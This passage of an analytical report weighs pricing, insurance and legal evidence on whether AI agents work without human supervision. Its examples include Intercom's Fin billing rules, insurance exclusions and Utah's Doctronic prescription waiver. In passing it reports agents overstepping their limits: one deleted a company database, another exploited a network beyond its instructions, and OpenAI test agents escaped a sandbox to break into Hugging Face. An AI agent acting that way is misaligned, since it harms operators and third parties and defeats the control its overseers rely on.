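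| Success rate | Profit per attempt, no penalty | Profit per attempt, $2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$0.05 | −$1.55 |
| 40% | $0.10 | −$1.10 |
| 67% | $0.37 | −$0.29 |
| 90% | $0.60 | $0.40 |

A vendor that charges only for success makes money even if its agent fails 60% of the time, so this pricing does little to separate good agents from mediocre ones. Adding a penalty for failure separates them much better.

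The 30 cents is close to what each attempt by Fin probably cost at first. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, recalls being told at launch that each resolution would cost $1.21. Poyar (2025), in *Intercom's decisive bet on AI*, puts Fin's early resolution rate at roughly 25%, which would make the cost about 30 cents per attempt. According to the billing software company Chargebee, Intercom's finance vice-president remembers a rate "in the 30s", which would make the cost about 36 to 47 cents per attempt.

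Intercom was losing 22 cents on every resolution, according to McCabe's figures. It accepted the loss to win customers, and expected cheaper models and a higher success rate to make Fin profitable later, which McCabe says happened. So a vendor with enough money can offer outcome-based pricing before its agent succeeds often enough to break even.

The price doesn't rule out hidden workers either. McCabe says a resolution by Intercom's own staff costs $26, including offices and benefits, so they couldn't be doing Fin's work for $0.99. Cheaper contractors could, although there is no evidence that any of these vendors uses them to do so.

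### What counts as a resolution

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent where their refund is, gets a useless answer and gives up. Some vendors would charge the shop for that answer, but not all.

Fin's billing rules count 24 hours of customer silence after an answer as an "assumed resolution", and the business using Fin pays for it. The business gets its money back if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. There is no charge if Fin detects that the customer is frustrated and passes the case to a person.

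Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, introduced new rules on 18 May 2026. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model assesses from the conversation whether the agent solved the problem. If the assessment is positive, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the shop's prepaid allowance. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution" and deducts nothing.

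HubSpot charges if the customer doesn't take the case to a person within 72 hours, according to TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*. Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer leaves unsatisfied, so it has to work out who was unsatisfied. Mansfield, an adviser to software buyers, lists the signs of dissatisfaction as negative feedback, a request for a person, and escalation to the service desk, but a customer who silently gives up shows none of these.

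| Vendor | What counts as success | If the customer silently gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms, or asks for no more help | Shop pays after 24 hours |
| Zendesk | No follow-up for 72 hours, and a model judges the problem solved | Shop pays only if the model is wrong |
| HubSpot | No escalation to a person for 72 hours | Shop pays |
| Salesforce | The agent resolves the issue from start to finish | Free in principle, but hard to detect |

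The same agent can make or lose money depending on which of these definitions applies. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 enquiries. It solves 500, passes 300 to employees, and gives useless answers to 200 customers who silently give up. Each attempt costs the vendor 30 cents, for a total of $300.

- If silence counts as success, the vendor bills for 700 enquiries at $1 each and makes $400.
- If a model recognises every real success and three quarters of the silent failures, the vendor bills for 550 and makes $250.
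- If only an explicit thank-you counts, and one satisfied customer in five sends one, the vendor bills for 100 and loses $200.

The true success rate is 50% throughout, but the advertised rate could be 70%, 55% or 10%. Rates from different vendors therefore can't be compared directly. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries on its own help site, while Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average of 67% for Fin. Both figures are self-reported, and the three-point difference doesn't show which agent is better.

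The shop's staff may also be slow to reply. Under rules described in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, an automatic reply to some tickets counted as a resolution if neither the customer nor an employee answered within 72 hours. In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported checking 100 real tickets and finding that about 30% weren't resolved automatically. The customer pointed out that staff may take longer than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons. A backlog of unanswered complaints would then count as successful automation. This was one company's informal check, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

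Zendesk (2026) says that a dedicated AI model "independently" confirms every resolution it charges for. Zendesk runs that model and gets paid for the resolutions it confirms, though the model may be independent of the agent. The model judges the text of the conversation, so if the agent promises a refund and the customer says thanks, it could confirm a resolution even if the money never arrives. A shop could test the model by checking a random sample of verified resolutions against its payment records.

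Fin's prices for sales enquiries create a sharper conflict of interest. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the seller's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that they don't. The seller writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, so Intercom earns about ten times as much when its own agent decides that a buyer qualifies.

### Paid results that still involve a person

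Sierra argues in *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) that outcome-based pricing works only if the software is highly autonomous and the result clearly comes from it. But in March 2026 Intercom broadened its definition of a paid result to include work that a person finishes, so the pricing model alone is not good evidence of autonomy.

Fin can now gather the facts of a billing dispute, make changes in a shop's systems and hand the case to an employee for confirmation. A shop that configured this handoff pays $0.99 for it, the same as for a full resolution. Intercom says that customers' policies and need for oversight sometimes require such handoffs. If an employee has to approve a refund before it takes effect, the refund is supervised, but the shop still pays for it as a successful outcome. A rise in paid outcomes could therefore mean that people are supervising more of Fin's work.

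The resolution rate is a better measure because it excludes these handoffs. Intercom defines it as the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, but the billing rules are looser. According to Sher, a conversation still counts as a resolution if an employee takes it over or closes it by hand, as long as Fin has answered and hasn't escalated it. A conversation in which the customer asks for a person can also count, if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer then stops replying.

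Outcome-based pricing also gives vendors an incentive to make it harder to ask for an employee or to be slow to detect frustration, because a vendor usually earns nothing when a customer asks for an employee and gets one. Intercom's rules limit this by making escalation the default when Fin detects frustration. A business using an agent could check for this problem by comparing how often its customers ask for an employee with how often they reach one.

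The number of seats a customer buys may be more informative than its bill for results. O'Reilly says some customers bought too many seats and too few Fin resolutions, and that Intercom now lets them move money between the two. A customer that handles the same number of enquiries with half the seats has probably reduced its staff's involvement. But the remaining staff might be reviewing Fin's work, so the number of seats doesn't directly measure supervision.

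### Refunds and a million-dollar promise

Intercom also offers two guarantees. Under the *Fin Guarantee* (2025), new customers can ask for their money back within 90 days if they have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations. The refund covers only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million. A customer paying $0.99 per resolution would need more than a million resolutions in three months to reach that limit, so the high limit serves mostly as advertising.

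Refunding the fee covers little of a customer's loss when an agent makes expensive mistakes. If Fin wrongly paid 500 shoppers $40 each, the shop would lose $20,000, but the fees for those conversations would come to only $495. The guarantee's terms don't mention indirect ("consequential") losses, such as sales lost because an agent wrongly told shoppers that a product was discontinued. Customers also accept Intercom's general terms of service, so to find out who bears these losses, a buyer would need to check the full contract for exclusions and for a cap on the vendor's total liability.

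The guarantee doesn't require customers to keep a human reviewer. This is only weak evidence that nobody reviews Fin's work, since customers can look up and check every conversation they paid for.

Faughnan's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* describes Intercom's other guarantee, under which the company pays $1 million if Fin's resolution rate doesn't reach 65%. Only customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month are eligible. At the list price, a customer of that size with a 65% rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so the penalty equals roughly six months of fees, or longer if the customer has a discount.

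This guarantee is much better evidence of confidence than a refund. The average rate was only two points above the target in March 2026, so some companies were probably below it. But Intercom counts customers who go silent as resolved, and the payment depends on the overall rate, not on harm. An agent could give thousands of customers wrong answers and still meet the target if they didn't ask for more help. A company just above 65% would also have a reason to let its help pages go out of date, since a slightly lower rate would earn it $1 million.

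### When mistakes are expensive

Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, and its vendor charges $0.99 per success and spends $0.30 per attempt. The vendor can afford a penalty of at most about $68 per mistake, which would cover a wrong $40 refund but not a $200 one. To cover a $10,000 loss on each mistake, it would have to charge about $101 per success. So a vendor that charges less than a dollar either doesn't expect to pay for losses that large or thinks they will be extremely rare.

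Outcome-based pricing suits customer service partly because most mistakes there do little harm and many show up quickly. Sierra also lists processed insurance claims and completed mortgage applications among the results it could charge for. These are easy to count, but if an agent wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer will have paid for a successful result long before the decision is overturned. Overturning it may take the claimant months, and some may never try.

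A vendor could accept a penalty for every decision that an appeal overturns, but the larger the penalty, the more reason it has to employ reviewers. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and the penalty is $68, a vendor saves at most 68 cents per case by checking, so a $5 review isn't worth it. If the penalty is $10,000, checking could save up to $100 per case, so the vendor has good reason to pay for the same review.

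## Insurance policies that cover or exclude agents' actions

A vendor that can't afford to pay $10,000 for each of its agent's mistakes can buy insurance against them. An insurer's promise to pay can be better evidence of the agent's reliability than the vendor's own promise, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the agent. But a policy covers only certain losses, and outsiders rarely see the wording that defines them.

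### What a policy pays for

A trigger is the event that must happen before the insurer pays, such as a break-in to a company's computers. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, a sublimit is a lower cap on one type of loss, and an exclusion removes a type of loss from coverage. Insurers normally set prices using loss history, the record of how often similar customers have claimed and how much the claims cost.

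A sublimit can make cover look much larger than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose $5 million of cyber insurance might pay only $500,000 for a claim involving AI. If an agent caused a $2 million loss, the company would bear $1.5 million of it, even though it could truthfully report having $5 million of insurance and being covered for AI.

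The payment can also depend on how many events the insurer counts. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, points out that thousands of agent actions might be one event or many. Suppose a company's agent makes the same mistake with 2,000 customers, and each mistake costs the company $5,000. The company's policy pays up to $5 million per event, but the company bears the first $10,000 of each. The insurer pays $5 million if the mistakes count as one event, but nothing if they count as 2,000, because each loss is then below $10,000.

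### Losses without a break-in

An agent with valid credentials can cause a loss that triggers none of a company's usual insurance policies. For example, nobody had broken in when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

| Policy | Usual trigger | Why an agent's mistake may not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Unauthorised access, malicious code or an attack that overloads a system | The company gave the agent its access |
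| Errors and omissions (professional mistakes) | A claim that the company did something wrong | The company may have lost only its own money, or may have taken reasonable care |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, or harm such as defamation | A wrong refund is none of these |

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair security faults. The agent exploits one of the faults, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No conventional hacker is involved, and the agent's access may have been authorised at first. The company could argue that the access became unauthorised once the agent exceeded its instructions, but the insurer could dispute that.

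In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stewarts says typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, so the victim of such an attack could probably claim. The agent's operator would find it harder to claim on its own cyber policy for harm to others, unless that policy covers "system failure" and the facts fit the definition.

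*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports on Erin Kenneally's study of 357 public AI incidents, which found that no standard cyber precaution applied in 329 of them. A login check can keep out an intruder, but it can't show that an authorised agent made the right decision. Public incidents aren't a random sample, and Kenneally runs a company that aims to supply underwriters with new kinds of evidence, so the company benefits if underwriters find the old kinds inadequate.

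One commercial property firm tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy instead, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

### Insurers that exclude AI

Much of the US market uses standard policy wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The main one, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A second, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists a third, CG 35 08, for liability arising from a company's products and completed work.

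Hinton reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but notes that some haven't used them. Neither figure shows how many customers have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. An insurer can easily file an exclusion and decide later whether to use it, so a filing is weaker evidence than a refusal to renew a customer's policy without an exclusion.

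Some exclusions in other types of insurance are much broader. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely incorporates it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 AI threats. It found that a Berkley exclusion written for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes removes cover for 39 of the threats. ISO's general liability wording clearly removes cover for three, but a court could read it broadly enough to remove many more.

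These exclusions apply whether or not a person reviewed the AI's work. ISO defines generative AI by its "ability to create content or responses". Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that this definition covers both chatbots that wait for the next question and agents that act. A company whose staff check every word its chatbot writes could therefore lose the same cover as one whose agents work alone. The spread of such exclusions isn't evidence that companies have stopped supervising their agents.

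An exclusion for AI losses suggests that the insurer thinks the risk is real but can't price it. An insurer that expected almost no such losses would have little reason to exclude them and annoy its customers, and one that could predict the losses could charge for covering them. But some insurers may be copying the standard form, and others may want to sell the same cover separately. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand" from customers who want their cover back.

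### Insurers that cover it

Other insurers now offer affirmative cover, which expressly includes losses caused by AI. Armilla AI (2026), a specialist backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. Its policy covers claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions, improper use of tools or "escalation errors". These errors could include failing to pass a case to a person, so the policy isn't written only for agents that always work alone.

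Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, insurance that backs the performance guarantees AI sellers give their customers. Like other warranties, these guarantees are evidence of how well a system works, but not of who supervises it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, offers policies of up to $50 million and wrote AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes AIUC's plan to sell standards, audits and insurance together, with prices that reflect how safe an agent is. To be certified, agents must pass tests that are repeated every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has a policy linked to AIUC-1, but this doesn't show what the policy's limit and exclusions are, or whether ElevenLabs' customers must keep people involved.

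Certification sold with a policy is weak evidence when the certifier doesn't pay the claims. Armilla includes certification with every policy. Armilla and AIUC are both managing general agents, which arrange policies for insurers that bear most or all of the losses. Such firms usually earn commission on each sale, so they have some incentive to certify generously. The insurers have a reason to check their work, but customers can't see how thoroughly they do so.

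Insurers may now be advertising more AI coverage than their contracts provide. Of the 461 combinations of product and threat on which insurers took a visible position, Leung and colleagues classed 53% as covered, 20% as excluded and the rest as unclear. They counted a threat as covered if the marketing named it, and expect that reading the contracts would give a much lower figure. A follow-up study they cite compared the list of threats with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy that appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents. Drift may be under-reported because it is gradual, but insurers don't seem to choose which threats to cover based on how often they occur.

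### New wording after the summer's incidents

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other AI developers led insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley to review their cyber policies. In August, Reuters found that most were clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said its policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident.

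Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision on its own, which some insurers may treat as outside cyber insurance. The second exclusion would be much more informative about unsupervised operation than a general AI exclusion, because it specifically excludes losses from an agent's independent decisions.

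Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October that some UK insurers were adding affirmative AI wording to major commercial policy types, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions. "Silent AI" refers to policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The contrast may partly come from comparing different kinds of insurance. The standard US exclusions are for general liability, whereas Infosecurity Magazine found that leading cyber insurers were adding AI cover. Comparing the same type of policy in both countries would test whether they differ.

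Brokers have argued against broad exclusions. The head of the broker Marsh warns that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He may be right, but Marsh makes money by arranging cover that customers want to buy.

### What underwriters ask about human oversight

Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, and how it hands cases to people. Ideally, the applicant would also supply the agent's override rate, or how often people reject its decisions. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which benefits if insurers adopt more technical assessments.

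Mondaq reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human oversight from AI that runs with little or none. It recommends asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, but that person may never look at the agent's work. Override rates, like other intervention rates, also fall when reviewers stop paying attention. An underwriter would therefore learn more from a test with planted errors, like Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

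These are mostly recommendations, so they don't establish what insurers require. ISO's exclusion takes no account of human review, and Armilla AI's announcement doesn't mention it as a condition of cover, though the policy itself or an individual customer's terms could still require it. Armilla expects its customers to reduce supervision. Its head of policy told Newsmax that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is to replace much of people's assistance and oversight in decisions. The company tests models before it insures them and avoids covering some uses altogether, including medical diagnosis and mental health.

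A discount for human review would be useful evidence because it would show how much an insurer values the review. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. If an insurer charged $130,000 a year to cover an agent working without a reviewer and $100,000 to cover the same agent with one, it would be valuing the review at roughly $30,000 a year. If the difference fell to $5,000 after several years of claims, that would be good evidence that the agent needed less supervision. A drop before any claims came in might only mean that the insurer was competing for customers.

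### Ten thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 losses a year, which would cost $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of losses has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10.$$

The total will therefore usually be between $80 million and $120 million. An insurer that charged $12,500 per policy would collect $125 million, enough to pay the claims in about 99 years out of 100.

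If every policyholder's agent runs on the same model, and losses happen only when that model fails, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. It would need 80 years of premiums to cover that one year.

The insurer would still be exposed to a disastrous loss if only half the risk were shared. If each policy had a 0.5% chance of a loss of its own, and there were a 0.5% chance of a shared fault causing a loss on every policy, claims would come to around $50 million in a normal year, with a one in 200 chance of about $10 billion.

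Real agents don't all depend on one model, though Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If each of three providers served a third of the policyholders and had a separate 1% chance of failing each year, the insurer would face a loss of about $3.3 billion roughly once every 33 years. Many developers also keep a backup with a different provider, which helps if a model goes offline but not if it stays online and gives wrong answers that nobody notices. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes from illustrative models that redundancy and better detection reduce separate failures but don't remove the risk from a fault that every agent shares.

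Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one AI provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers. They considered catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, but there is no agreed, measurable event to trigger the payment.

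For now, insurers control this risk with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of an outside company's model, including its hallucinations (false statements that it presents as fact). This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the coverage a customer thought it was buying, because many of an agent's mistakes begin with its model. If an agent issued a wrong refund, the insurer and the customer might argue over whether the model or the customer's settings caused it. They would need detailed logs to settle the dispute, but Li, an actuary, describes agents' audit trails as thin in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

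### Which policies would be strong evidence

Insurers have little loss history for agents. Marsh's chief executive described "very limited claim activity to date" in October, and Leung and colleagues found no published record of claims for any of the affirmative products. By contrast, Swiss Re already had enough data to compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers.

A few years without claims wouldn't show that an insurer is charging enough. In the example where all 10,000 policies fail together, the insurer has an 82% chance of going 20 years without paying anything, and it could still be charging far too little. Claims data are therefore much better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about mistakes that affect many policies at once.

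Insurers can sometimes set a sensible price without a long claims history. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers in the 1970s rated the risk of incidents accurately with very little data, helped by their own engineers and inspections. For agents, Trout and colleagues propose using test results until there are enough claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing policies from records of what agents did. These methods could work, but the prices would still be based on forecasts, and some underwriters may be overconfident. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only a fifth of businesses in another said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap only suggests overconfidence.

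The strongest evidence would come from insurers that had a lot to lose and had already lost some of it:

| Sign | What would make it strong | What would make it weak |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Large compared with the damage the agent could do | A small sublimit inside a large policy |
| Human review | The contract covers unreviewed actions expressly | An announcement that doesn't mention review |
| Price | Based on claims from similar agents | Based on a test that the seller of the policy designed |
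| Reinsurance (insurance for insurers) | Covers a fault in a shared model | Excludes the model provider's failures |
| Paid claims | The insurer pays, then renews on similar terms | No claims on a few new policies |

Even the largest current limits are weak by this standard. Trout and colleagues think $50 million is between a tenth and a hundredth of the cover the biggest deployments will need. Reinsurance would add a second company's judgement, and reinsurers have particular reason to worry about shared faults because each covers many insurers at once.

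A policy that expressly covers agents' unreviewed actions would show that the insurer is willing to bear the risk of unsupervised operation, but the customer might still keep its reviewers. A policy that requires review would give the customer a reason to keep them, since it could lose its cover by removing them. But the reviewers might approve everything without reading it, and the insurer might not discover this until it investigated a claim.

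The terms on which an insurer renews a policy after paying a claim would be especially informative. Suppose an insurer pays $20 million because an unsupervised agent approved thousands of bad insurance applications. If the insurer then renews the policy at a similar price without requiring a person to review the agent's decisions, it still thinks the policy is worth selling. If it adds a review requirement, or excludes decisions that no person approved, the agent's owner will have to have people review the decisions again or bear the next loss itself.

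## Laws and licences that require or waive a human

A law can forbid an agent to act without human review, whereas an insurer can only make review a condition of paying a claim. When a government waives such a law for one company, it often publishes the terms, so outsiders can see which human duty it has removed.

### What an agent can be accountable for

Suppose a shop announces that its agent is now "accountable" for the whole returns process. If an employee ran that process badly, the shop could dismiss her, and a customer might be able to sue her. The shop can switch the agent off, but the agent has no wages to lose, owns nothing and can't be sued.

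The agent can only have operational responsibility, meaning it must reach the right result and not just complete one step. It has to ask for the missing photograph of the lamp, notice a failed payment and try again. Legal liability, the duty to compensate someone for harm, stays with people and companies, though the shop and its vendor can divide the cost by contract, often with a cap.

A company that says it takes full responsibility for its agent may also be promising very little, because the law may already hold it responsible. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to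 pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, so the case leaves open some questions about agents that take actions.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

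The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. If a defect injures people, damages their private property or destroys their private data, the maker has to compensate them even if it took reasonable care. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if an AI agent wrongly refused a shopper a $40 refund, the shopper would need another legal route.

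None of these rules requires a person to check anything. They give companies a financial reason to prevent mistakes, and a company can use automated checks instead of reviewers if it finds them cheaper.

### European rules that keep a person in place

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with enough competence and authority.

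Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a company could probably comply by having someone who monitors the system and can intervene, so a compliant agent may still run unsupervised as defined here. A refund agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

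According to National Law Review, an EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 also postponed these duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The delay gave companies more time to comply, so it is weak evidence that European lawmakers think agents need less oversight.

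Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand that a human intervene, but the intervention can come after the decision has taken effect.

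Putting an employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily exempt a company from Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue, in which people who approve many decisions check them less carefully.

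### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

In the United States, state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medicines. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies that want to test AI, and in October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement to let an AI from Doctronic, a health start-up, renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title.

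A patient proves his identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Some of these drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, carry serious risks.

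When the pilot became public in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". The state's own announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the system "autonomous AI". But the agreement required a doctor to review every renewal at first. It then reduced the review in stages, as does a later agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments:

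| Stage | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Review of a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Doctronic's AI is therefore supervised in the first stage, but from the second stage the waiver lets it decide on renewals without a doctor seeing them before they go out. A pharmacist still sees each renewal before handing over the pills. Renewals are labelled as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can send any of them to a Doctronic doctor.

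Utah has since made the first stage longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. If the groups match the nine or more classes in the original drug list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. Common medicines would reach 250 reviews sooner, so doctors would stop reviewing them long before rare ones.

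Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want fewer doctors' reviews. It charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. If a doctor costs the company $120 an hour, two minutes of review would use up the whole fee.

### The name on the prescription

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even in the later stages, when that doctor may never have seen it. The office describes this doctor as accountable and says licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched". But under the original agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against doctors who only lend their names to AI renewals and have no direct contact with the patient.

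Patients keep their right to sue, but that doesn't settle how a court would treat the claim. In an ordinary malpractice case, a patient has to show that a professional fell below the expected standard, which is harder if no professional made the decision. Michelle Mello of Stanford argued that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state later told its medical board that it had updated the terms to clarify liability.

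Becker's reported in January that Doctronic had malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, but didn't name the insurer. The office says companies in the pilots must either have malpractice cover for AI or insure themselves, though the agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 has no insurance clause. Without the insurer's name and the policy's limit, outsiders can't tell how much money another company is risking on the AI.

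### What the first five months found

The state published results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before accepting the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referred cases didn't need a doctor.

Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want to hold about 65 of them. In the second stage, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a doctor looked at them. In the third stage, doctors would probably see only three to seven of the 65.

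A renewal that was held would not necessarily have harmed the patient. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system.

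Nolla's AI must reach at least 95% agreement with its reviewers to advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's AI, at 91%, would not meet that standard. Doctronic's original agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a second doctor might also fall short of 95%.

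The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review, which it had no plans for in March, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first term ended in October. Any continuation needs a new decision, according to the office's FAQ, which doesn't mention whether the office made one. The waiver is clear evidence that Utah was willing to let an AI renew prescriptions alone, but there is no public evidence that Doctronic's AI has done so.

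### Waivers beyond Doctronic

Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026. August AI's pilot covers refills, and Expect Fitness's covers exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla's goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can choose a patient's first prescription, though only from eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). The office says that two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the programme.

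Utah's programme is open to any regulated industry, but all five companies the office names in its FAQ work in health. The office says this is because medicine is one of the most heavily regulated activities in the state.

In public administration and finance, the closest equivalents are general laws. Since 2017, German authorities have been able to issue some decisions entirely by machine, if another law allows it and the decision involves no discretion. This rule suits a tax assessment that follows from a formula. It is older than today's agents, so it isn't evidence that anyone trusts them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, so lenders, for example, can make more decisions without meaningful human involvement. People can still ask for a human to intervene, and decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted.

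General laws like these are weaker signs than Utah's waiver because nobody has to announce that they are relying on them. An AI customer service agent usually needs no waiver, since no law requires a person to answer complaints.

### How much a waiver proves

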